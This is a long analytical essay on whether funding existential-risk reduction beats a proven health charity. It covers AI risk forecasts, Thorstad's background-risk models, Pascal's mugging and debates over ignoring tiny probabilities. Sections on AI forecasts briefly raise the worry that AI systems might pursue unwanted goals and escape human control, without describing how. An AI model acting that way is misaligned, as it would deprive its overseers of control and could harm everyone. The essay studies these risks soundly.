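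The same reply uses asteroid surveys as an example of a project that could plausibly have high returns. It assumes that the chance of an extinction-level impact in a given century is one in a million, and that ruling one out cost about $100 million. That is roughly $10,000 per expected life saved among people now alive. This calculation is generous to the surveys, since they don't deflect asteroids. Even at $10,000 a life, they beat the example's charity only if the donor also gives considerable weight to future generations.

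In a comment under the reply, *Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity*, Karnofsky wrote that he had always agreed with its title, and that the chance of a vast gain neither disqualifies a project nor shows that it is a good one. That seems right. In the simplest model, the programme either saves the estimated 8,000 lives or achieves nothing, and it beats the charity if its chance of working is above 25%. The donor has to look at the programme to judge that chance.

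Karnofsky's objection went beyond changing the numbers, however. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that even after people have adjusted a probability for their doubts, they should be more hesitant to act on it if they are unsure of the reasoning behind it. This extra hesitation is easy to justify when they could learn more by waiting, but its purpose is less clear when they have to choose now, because the adjusted probability should already include their doubt.

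Ord and Karnofsky both recommend moving an uncertain estimate towards what one would believe without the argument behind it. This usually raises a tiny probability of catastrophe and lowers an impressive estimate of a programme's effect. Suppose an analyst puts a risk at 1 in 100,000 and thinks a programme would halve it, saving 40,000 lives in expectation. If doubts about the first estimate raise the risk to 1 in 10,000, and doubts about the second cut the programme's effect from 50% to 1%, the expected number of lives saved falls to 8,000. Corrections of different sizes could have raised the total instead. A donor who makes only one of the two corrections will get a biased answer.

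### Forecasts of AI risk

The best-known attempt to collect careful estimates of existential risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events a few months or years ahead. After they had argued with one another and revised their forecasts, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median expert on AI gave it 3%.

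The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from any cause was about 1%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* pointed out that Ord's figure of 16% is sixteen times as high, and about two and a half times the experts' median. The comparison is a little unfair because Ord's figure covers all existential risk, not only extinction.

Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is far above the one-in-a-billion estimates that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg had in mind. Price likewise argues that worries about AI are not comparable to Pascal's mugging, because the probabilities that AI researchers have given are far too high.

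By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions could be checked. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

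Four surprises in the same direction are worth taking seriously, but they count for less than four independent ones because the same advances in AI led to all of them. The participants weren't simply pessimistic about technology, since they expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was and machines to be removing far more carbon dioxide from the air than they were.

Over all the tournament questions checked so far, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much existential risk they expected. These results don't support the conclusion that the people who expected faster progress must also be right about extinction.

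### AI progress since late 2025

AI has progressed faster than sceptics expected in late 2025, when Bouchard put the chance of AGI in the next decade at much less than 0.05%. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do, based on how long a skilled person takes to do them. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, METR recalled that this length had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 for the most capable models, and warned that the margins of error were still very wide. In November it reported that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models were completing tasks of up to 27 hours with a 50% success rate.

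Forecasters who follow the subject closely have been too cautious as well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports on the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of experts and superforecasters. The experts gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Most of the panel presumably didn't expect this within about a year, although the result doesn't make 60% wrong.

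In spring 2026 the panel's experts predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Experts and superforecasters had also raised their estimates of how much AI will change society by 2040, the superforecasters by almost twice as much.

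Results like these are relevant to estimates of when transformative AI might arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster gains on tests. The link is loose, because two people can expect the same test scores and disagree about how much the scores mean.

The progress is evidence against the arguments behind the lowest estimates, which matters in Ord and colleagues' formula. Suppose someone was 95% confident in an argument that put the chance of AGI in the next decade at 0.05%, and thought the chance would be 20% if the argument was wrong. Their overall estimate should have been about 1%. If a year of surprises cut their confidence in the argument to 50%, their estimate should now be about 10%.

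But fast progress is not itself a measure of extinction risk. A model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might be easy or hard to control, and the proof would be little evidence either way. The risk also depends on whether AI systems will pursue goals that people don't want, whether people will notice in time, and whether the systems could kill everyone. Better AI might also help people prevent other catastrophes.

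### The newest estimates

In September 2026 several AI researchers publicly gave high estimates. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported one of them, and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gives the period as the next ten years. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. "Meaningful risk" could mean quite different probabilities.

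These people know the technology well, but they chose to speak out, so their figures can't be treated as typical of the field. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That suggests the worry is widespread, but someone could want a slowdown because of a 1% risk, a 30% risk, or concern about jobs.

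The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* provides more systematic figures. It surveyed a panel in May and June 2026 about the risk of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answers depended on how quickly AI advances by 2030.

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
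|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

"Slow" here means that AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and "rapid" means it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. The catastrophe in the question is much less severe than extinction, but a 10% chance that at least 800 million people die still means at least 80 million expected deaths, as many as in the example's 1% chance that everyone dies.

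The last row shows how much the speed of progress should change an estimate. If we ignore the cases in between, a donor who thought slow and rapid progress equally likely would put the risk by 2100 at 6%. If recent events raised the donor's confidence in rapid progress from 50% to 90%, the estimate would rise to 9.2%. That increase is substantial, but much smaller than the change in the donor's confidence.

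The donor has to supply those weights. The panel's early results included a figure of 23% for rapid progress by 2030. According to a correction to Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, this is a forecast of the share of panel members who will think in 2030 that progress has been rapid. The donor can't use it as a weight, because it isn't the probability that those members will be right.

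## Does a higher risk always make neglect more costly?

If only people alive today count, a higher risk makes neglect worse. Cutting a 1% risk of extinction by a tenth saves 8 million expected lives, while cutting a 20% risk by a tenth saves 160 million. This may not hold if future people count too. A high risk this century often means a high risk in later centuries, and if humanity will probably die out soon anyway, there is less of a future to protect.

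### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because survivors of the 99% war could rebuild and Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

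A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would have 10<sup>18</sup> years of life between them, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a hundred years each. This is where Bostrom gets the figure of a hundred million lives for a cut in risk of one in a hundred million. If people settle space and minds can run on computers, Bostrom's estimate rises to 10<sup>52</sup> lives. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, Bostrom says, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (That is an understatement. As Grilo, in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, points out, the numbers multiply to ten billion times more than Bostrom said.)

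Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He doesn't treat the rule as absolute, since people have other moral aims.

Both calculations multiply the reduction in risk by the value of everything humanity could achieve. That is correct only if humanity avoids every later catastrophe too.

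### What if the danger never goes away?

Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, uses a model by Toby Ord that includes the later catastrophes. Each century is worth *v* if humanity survives it. Every century has the same risk *r* of extinction, and nothing has any value afterwards. This century is then worth (1 − *r*)*v* on average, the next is worth (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup>*v*, and so on. The whole future is worth:

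*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 1% it is worth 99.

Suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and doesn't affect later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the centuries after it, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore:

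*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

The initial level of risk cancels out of the calculation, so halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are each worth half a century's value. The next table shows why, using a programme that cuts this century's risk by a tenth.

| Risk per century | Gain this century | Gain in later centuries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.02*v* | 0.08*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 10% | 0.01*v* | 0.09*v* | 0.1*v* |
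| 1% | 0.001*v* | 0.099*v* | 0.1*v* |

A higher risk still makes the programme worth more to people living this century, but it reduces the programme's value to later generations by exactly the same amount.

If the programme cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. A one-point cut is worth 0.01 × *v*/*r*, which is 0.05*v* when the risk is 20% and *v* when it is 1%. But a one-point cut removes a twentieth of a 20% risk and all of a 1% risk, and eliminating a risk is presumably much harder than reducing it by a twentieth. A donor therefore needs to know how large a cut the money would buy at each level of risk.

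The $10 million programme in the earlier example lowered the risk by one in a million. Suppose a century is worth 10 billion lives.

| What counts | Expected lives the programme saves |
|---|---|
| Only people alive today | 8,000 |
| Everyone, if the total risk stays at 20% a century | 50,000 |
| Everyone, if the total risk stays at 1% a century | 1 million |
| Everyone, if 10<sup>16</sup> more people will live once this danger has passed | 10 billion |

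The charity saves 2,000 lives, leaving aside its long-run effects, so the programme does better than the charity in every row of the table. Thorstad's model removes the astronomical numbers without making the programme a bad choice. He accepts that work on existential risk could still be quite valuable, but thinks that people who believe the risk is high have overstated its value.

### Growth and lasting protection

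The model assumes that every century is equally valuable. If the population grows or people's lives improve, later centuries will be worth more. Thorstad considers linear growth, in which the tenth century is worth ten times as much as this one, and quadratic growth, in which it is worth a hundred times as much. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth:

| Risk per century | No growth | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
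|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1*v* | 0.5*v* | 4.5*v* |
| 2% | 0.1*v* | 5*v* | 495*v* |
| 0.2% | 0.1*v* | 50*v* | 49,950*v* |

Growth makes the programme more valuable in every case, but it helps far more when the risk is low, because people have to survive long enough to benefit from it. Exponential growth is the exception. If each century were worth at least 25% more than the last, forever, the future would have infinite value even at a 20% risk. Thorstad finds that implausible. If income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would exceed $10<sup>100</sup> within 110 centuries.

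A programme might also protect more than one century. Removing all risk for the next ten centuries is worth 10*v*, but cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only about 0.56*v*, because humanity still faces an 18% risk each century.

Many programmes would last less than a century, though a shield against asteroids might last for thousands of years. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* adapts the model to work in years, and gives the example of a law restricting the computing power available for AI, which the next government repeals after five years. If such a law halved the risk of extinction while it lasted, the simple model would value it at about two and a half years of human civilisation.

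### Three corrections to the large estimates

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) applies similar reasoning to published estimates. The three mistakes are to confuse the risk over all of history with the risk in one century, to ignore other dangers, and to assume that the population will be as large as it could be.

Bostrom's cut of one in a hundred million is larger than it sounds because it is a cut in the total risk over a billion years. If the risk is the same in every century, it would have to be below about 2 in a million per century for humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%. People alive today may be able to reduce the risk this century, but they have little control over the risk a million years from now.

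The other dangers make up the background risk, which is the risk of catastrophe that remains after a programme has done its work. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its size. They assumed that, without such a catastrophe, 10 billion people would live on Earth for a million years. Thorstad recalculated the cost per year of life saved, first assuming that the total risk from all causes is 20% a century, then also assuming that the programme protects only this century. The table uses the highest risk from each of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three methods.

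| Biological risk per century | Original cost per year of life | With a 20% total risk | Protecting only this century as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.125 | $50 | $250 |
| 0.014% | $18 | $7,100 | about $35,000 |
| 0.008% | $31 | $12,500 | about $60,000 |

The best health charities save a year of life for about $100, so a donor should prefer them to every programme in the last column. A government that pays up to $100,000 for a year of life should still fund all three. The corrections therefore matter much more to the donor than to the government.

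Estimates of the future population also vary enormously. The philosopher William MacAskill imagines 10 billion people living on Earth for 500 million years, which comes to 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> lives. But women in most rich countries have fewer than two children on average, and birth rates are falling elsewhere. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the world settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, about two million times fewer than MacAskill's figure.

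Thorstad argues that population size matters even if people settle the galaxy, though he doesn't claim to predict birth rates thousands of years ahead. Christian Tarsney had modelled settlers spreading at a tenth of the speed of light, and found that spending $1 million on survival could beat spending it on health if the risk of extinction was below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad assumed instead that each colony takes a thousand years to fill up before it sends out new settlers, which lowers the threshold to about 0.15% a century.

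These corrections overlap, so one can't just multiply them. At a risk of 20% a century, MacAskill's figure of 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> lives drops to about 40 billion, even if the population never falls. That is already close to Geruso and Spears's total, so adding their forecast changes the result much less than it would have changed the original figure.

### A short time of perils

Thorstad's corrections for continuing risk lose most of their force if the time of perils hypothesis is true and the danger will soon pass. If the danger lasts *N* centuries and the safe future afterwards is worth *S*, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth:

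*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)<sup>*N* − 1</sup> × *S*

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which is never more than *f* × *v*. The rest is the gain from the safe future. It multiplies the extra chance of surviving this century by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of what follows. With a risk of 20% in each dangerous century, a cut of a tenth is worth:

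| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

The large values require both a short dangerous period and a very low risk afterwards. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who faces the same risk every day this year. The first person should do almost anything to survive the weekend. The second might as well enjoy themselves, because they will almost certainly die whatever they do today.

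If all the danger falls in this century, a higher risk makes neglect more costly again, because the gain from the safe future is proportional to *r*. If the danger lasts *N* centuries, that gain rises with the risk only until the risk reaches 1/*N* per century, which is 10% for ten centuries. At 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains less than it would at 10%, because humanity is more likely to die out in one of the other nine centuries.

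Bostrom gives several reasons to expect the risk to fall eventually. A disaster on one planet couldn't kill people living on many others. Once people have invented almost everything they can, few dangerous technologies will be left to discover. Superintelligent machines might also warn people of danger.

Thorstad replies that settling other planets would mainly protect people from natural disasters. Ord puts the natural risk this century at 1 in 10,000, out of a total existential risk of 1 in 6. A small colony on Mars probably wouldn't stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth. Ord and others also hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad says they haven't explained how that would make the risk thousands of times lower.

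Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but points out that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most of the feared risks come from new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous. For example, people who learned to deflect asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it.

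*High risk, low reward* leaves out the possibility that AI itself will end the time of perils, because Thorstad thought the subject too large for one paper. This is a big omission, since Ord considers AI the largest risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that the danger from superintelligent AI may come only once. It won't kill people if it is impossible to build or if they survive its arrival. A friendly superintelligence might then remove the other dangers as well. A one-time danger fits Bostrom's calculation much better than a risk that returns every century. But surviving the first superintelligence might not protect people from the next one, so the argument also depends on the friendly one staying in control.

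The risk might also fall gradually. In the comments under Chappell's post on high stakes, one reader objected that a time of perils requires absurd confidence about the distant future, then withdrew the objection after realising that a risk of about 1/*N* in century *N* already makes the expected length of the future infinite.

That infinite sum grows very slowly. If the risk is 1 in 5 this century, 1 in 6 in the next, 1 in 7 in the one after, and so on, the sum comes to only about 58*v* after a billion years. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 1.5*v*, which is fifteen times as much as in the simple model but far below Bostrom's figures. A gradual decline in risk produces astronomical value only if later centuries are also worth much more than this one.

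### The argument over a 1% chance

In May 2025, Mathers asked the EA Forum for answers to these arguments in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*. Chappell's post that October criticised *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), an early version of *High risk, low reward*. In the early version, Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and concluded that a high risk may count against the overwhelming importance of reducing it. In the later version, he called the arguments for the hypothesis inconclusive. Chappell replied that neither verdict is enough, because a hypothesis that is probably false can still account for most of the expected value.

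In the table above, the same cut in risk is worth 160*v* in the most favourable case and 0.1*v* in the simple model. Suppose a donor gives the favourable case a 1% probability and the simple model 99%. The expected value of the cut is then about 1.7*v*, seventeen times its value in the simple model. The simple model would contribute most of the total only if the donor put the probability of the favourable case below about 1 in 1,600.

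The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) used a similar argument with larger numbers in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. If Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>52</sup> lives has a 0.01% chance of being right, the expected number of lives is still 10<sup>48</sup>.

In his December reply to both of them, Thorstad called using such probabilities without arguing for them the "nontrivial probability gambit" and compared it to Pascal's wager. Someone who gives a small probability to a god who rewards belief should also consider a god who punishes it, and can settle the matter only by arguing about which is more likely.

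Thorstad also warned that the gambit becomes less effective when people repeat it. Suppose the case worth 160*v* depends on three independent claims, each with a 1% chance of being true. Its probability is then one in a million, and it contributes only 0.00016*v* to the expected value, far less than the simple model does. The claims may not be independent, though. If people settle thousands of planets, a large population and a low risk of extinction both become more likely, so multiplying the claims' separate probabilities would give too low a figure.

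Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread the post. He said it explained how expected value works, and that the 1% was an illustration for readers who found it reasonable, not an attempt to persuade anyone who thought the true probability was negligible. Thorstad said he leaves his own probabilities out of academic papers because he hasn't given readers enough grounds to accept them.

Chappell is right about the 2022 paper, since showing that a hypothesis is probably false doesn't show that it can be ignored. But this doesn't establish what the probability is. A donor who wants to use 1% in a calculation needs a reason to choose it over one in a billion.

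A donor who uses 10<sup>-15</sup> also needs a reason, because Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's warning about flawed arguments applies to any probability that small. Unlike the compulsory Christmas carols, the time of perils has some reasons in its favour, including that people want to survive and will probably keep trying to make the world safer. These reasons may be weak, and they don't establish a probability of 1%, but they make one as low as 10<sup>-15</sup> hard to defend.

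Both sides therefore have a burden of proof. Anyone who relies on the long future to justify a programme has to argue that the probability is high enough to make the programme worthwhile, and anyone who dismisses the long future has to argue that it is too low. People who count only those alive today, or who accept the simple model, can often make the decision without settling this dispute.

### Would the people who survive have a long future?

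Grilo's objection applies even if a vast future is quite likely. Preventing near-term extinction makes the worst futures less likely, but it doesn't necessarily make the best ones much more likely. For example, the last person might die in 2050 instead of 2049. Grilo expects most of the probability to move to futures only slightly better than early extinction, and very little to astronomically good ones.

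Suppose possible futures contain 10 billion lives, 100 billion, a trillion, and so on. If the programme's effect on each future's probability halves at each step, each future adds five times as much expected value as the one before, and the largest futures account for most of the benefit. If the effect falls a hundredfold at each step, each future adds only a tenth as much as the one before, and the smallest futures account for nearly all the benefit. Grilo illustrates the second case with a curve that falls exponentially and is practically zero for a future of 10<sup>52</sup> lives, but has no measurements to support it.

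When Grilo made the same argument in the comments on Thorstad's December post, Chappell replied that this was again only one model of the future, and that a donor should also give some weight to models in which survival leads to a long future. Grilo thought such models were extremely implausible, and added that people tend to choose the weights without considering how large the stakes are. If someone automatically gives every model a weight of at least a few percent, the model with the largest numbers will determine their conclusion.

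The strength of the objection depends on what the programme does. Suppose astronomers deflect an asteroid that would have killed everyone. People are then roughly where they would have been if the asteroid had never existed, with the same chance of every possible future. If that included a 1 in 1,000 chance of a vast future, deflecting the asteroid restores that chance. The effect on the chance doesn't shrink just because the future is large.

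If a treaty delays a nuclear war by one year but the war then happens anyway, the treaty has gained everyone only a year of life. That could still be worth a great deal to the 8 billion people alive, but a donor who credits the treaty with part of the value of a billion-year future needs evidence that it makes the war less likely ever to happen.

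## Does the argument survive when the chance of making a difference is tiny?

A treaty might permanently prevent nuclear war, but one donor's gift to the campaign for it will almost certainly change nothing. Expected-value reasoning can still recommend the gift, because so many lives are at stake. This looks like a trick to many people. Bostrom dramatised the worry in his dialogue "Pascal's mugging", based on a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

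Hiller and Hasan retell the story in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023). An unarmed man stops Pascal in a dark alley and asks for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, promising to return the next day with twice as much. Pascal puts the chance of that at 1 in 1,000, so the man offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet, which makes the offer worth 20 livres in expectation. Whenever Pascal lowers the probability, the man can raise the reward. Eventually the man claims to have magic powers from the Seventh Dimension. Pascal can't call this impossible, so some reward is always large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet.

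Critics say that donors who pay for work on existential risk are in Pascal's position.

### The risk and the donor's chance

Price answered that estimates of AI risk are too high for the comparison. But the mugging depends on the chance of making a difference, which is the probability that a catastrophe would happen without a given action but not with it. It doesn't depend on the probability of the catastrophe itself. If the man in the alley offered to prevent a nuclear war that had a 10% chance of happening, his offer would be just as absurd.

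The $10 million programme in the running example has one chance in a million of preventing a catastrophe. A donor who gives $100,000 pays for a hundredth of the programme, and so has one chance in a hundred million of preventing the catastrophe. If the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, the gift lowers that to 9.999999%. The next table assumes that every dollar achieves as much as the last, which is unlikely at the largest scale.

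| Who gives | Chance of making a difference | Expected lives the programme saves | Lives the charity would save |
|---|---|---|---|
| One donor, $100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 80 | 20 |
| A hundred donors, $10 million | 1 in a million | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| A million donors, $100 billion | 1 in 100 | 80 million | 20 million |

A government that can spend $100 billion on a 1% chance of saving everyone has no reason to see the choice as a Pascal's mugging, where a tiny chance of a huge benefit is used to justify giving up money. A single donor might see it that way because their own chance of making the difference is tiny, even though each dollar reduces the risk by the same amount.

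Counting only people alive today also limits what a mugger can offer. Nobody can save more than 8 billion living people, so a promise with a 10<sup>-20</sup> chance of coming true is worth less than a billionth of a life. The problem is much harder for donors who accept Bostrom's astronomical values for the long future, which set no such limit.

### Ordinary chances of one in a million

People often act on very small chances without anyone calling them foolish. In a close election with 10 million voters, the chance that one vote decides the result is between one in 10 million and one in a million. If the better government is worth $1,000 to each of 10 million people, a vote for it is worth $1,000 in expectation even at the lower chance, though only a hundredth of a cent of that goes to the voter.

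A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, so the chance of a failure on a typical flight is around 1 in 100,000. The chance that the failure causes a fatal crash is less than 1 in a million, because airliners can fly on their remaining engines and pilots rehearse what to do. Pilots still plan for an engine failure before every take-off, and passengers would be alarmed if they stopped.

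The house in the earlier example has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down each year, or about one in a million over any eight hours. An owner who cancelled the insurance every night at bedtime and renewed it at breakfast would be ignoring a one-in-a-million risk each time.

These examples show that one in a million isn't too small to matter, but they differ from the donor's case in other ways. Wearing a seatbelt takes a second, while the donor gives up 20 lives that the charity would almost certainly save. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that people who wear seatbelts aren't fanatical, but denies that a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff therefore justifies every sacrifice.

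We have better evidence about house fires, engine failures and elections than about human extinction. Precautions against fires and crashes also work fairly predictably over millions of nights and flights. Extinction can happen only once, so even if a million donors fund a programme to prevent it, they will probably see no result.

### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

The philosopher Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, he argues that people who always maximise expected utility will sometimes ruin themselves for no good reason. His examples include the mugging and the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it first lands tails and wins 2<sup>*n*</sup> roubles for *n* heads. The chance of exactly *n* heads is 1/2<sup>*n*+1</sup>, so each result adds half a rouble to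 the expected winnings. There is no limit to *n*, so the total is infinite, and someone who cared only about expected roubles would pay any price to play. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that players should ignore the very unlikely results, and Monton calls his own view "Nicolausian discounting" after him.

It is hard to say where the threshold should be. If it is one in a million, the donor with $100,000 should ignore the programme, but if it is one in a billion, the donor should fund it. Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* lists this arbitrariness among the main objections and defends a version of the rule that depends on evidence instead. If nobody's evidence can distinguish one in a trillion from something far smaller, it may be reasonable to treat both as zero.

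That works against the mugger but less well against the programme. The donor's one-in-a-hundred-million chance comes from estimating what $100 billion would achieve and dividing by a million. The estimate may be poor, but dividing it doesn't make it worse, as long as the benefit is proportional to the money.

Ignoring risks below a probability threshold also leads to strange choices. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that people who do this will not care whether a risk is just under the threshold or far below it, or whether it would hurt one person or everyone. They will also refuse any bet that the ignored event will happen, however good the odds.

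Whether the rule ignores a risk also depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. A 10% chance of nuclear war this century is well above any plausible threshold. But the century has about 53 million minutes, and the chance that a war starts in any particular minute is about 1 in 530 million. Someone who divided the outcomes by minute and ignored any less likely than 1 in 100 million would ignore every possible war. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) raise this objection in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They suggest ranking the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignoring a small amount of probability at each end, except to break ties.

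This avoids the problem of the 53 million minutes, because the results at each end stay together however finely one divides them. But it gives strange advice about catastrophes. If each slice covers 1% of the probability, a catastrophe with a 0.5% chance falls inside the bottom slice, so the donor should choose the charity over a programme that would eliminate the risk. A catastrophe with a 10% chance extends well outside the slice, so the donor should still pay to reduce that chance by one in a hundred million.

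Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, explains why rules that ignore tiny probabilities don't exclude voting or donating to prevent human extinction. In both cases, the good and bad outcomes are already reasonably likely without one person's contribution, which only shifts a little probability from one to the other. Anyone who wants to reject the donation as a long shot therefore has to ignore tiny *differences* in probability.

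### What a million donors ignore together

If a million donors, each with $100,000, all ignored differences in probability of one in a hundred million, they would give to the charity and together save 20 million lives. If they all funded the programme instead, they would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point and save 80 million lives in expectation. By ignoring their individual effects, they would together pass up a 1% chance of saving humanity, which none of them considers too small to count.

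Tarsney proves that the same thing can happen to one person. The next table shows how many lives five options would save in four equally likely situations, for someone who ignores any difference of 1 in 4 or less. That threshold is unrealistically high, to keep the table short.

| Option | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Situation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
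| C | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

From each row to the next, one number falls by four and the others rise by one. The person ignores the 1-in-4 chance of the fall, so they prefer B to A, C to B, D to C and E to D. But E is worse than A in every situation, so they also prefer A to E, which makes their preferences circular.

A lower threshold makes the circle of preferences longer. Tarsney notes that someone who ignores differences below 10<sup>-15</sup> might need 10<sup>15</sup> steps to complete one, which makes the problem less serious in practice. He still thinks circular preferences are too serious a flaw to accept. Cibinel's *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) similarly argues that the view either leads to fanatical advice after all or produces circular preferences.

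This reasoning doesn't justify giving the mugger money. If a million people hand over their wallets, their chances of making a difference don't add up to 1%, because if he is lying to one of them, he is lying to all of them. The chances from donations do add up if the programme works roughly as its supporters think. But if the idea behind it is wrong, all million donations fail together, so the donors need evidence that their donations have a 1% chance of making a difference as a whole.

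### The price of every view

Fanaticism is the view that a chance, however tiny, of a large enough good can outweigh any certain good. Few people find it attractive, but Beckstead and Thomas show that rejecting it also has consequences that are hard to accept.

In their story, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. She accepts, since she gets ten times as much life for a very small risk. The devil then offers a hundred years at 99.9% of that chance, and so on. After 50,000 swaps, her ticket is good for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years but has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, and she dies that night.

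Each swap looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory has to accept one of three things:

- Recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. The last ticket really is better than the first.
- Timidity. At some point, no reward is large enough to justify a slightly higher risk.
- Non-transitivity. One option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

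A reckless theory has trouble with games like the St Petersburg game. It also ranks any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above every finite good, as in Pascal's original wager.

The obvious way to be timid is to cap how much value there can be. But then the value of helping people here depends on what has happened elsewhere. If distant galaxies once held enough happy people to bring the total near the cap, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would be worth almost nothing. Tarsney adds that long shots may be worth taking even with such a cap. If humanity will probably have a future whose value is close to the cap, saving one more life adds almost nothing, and a tiny cut in the risk of losing that future can be worth more.

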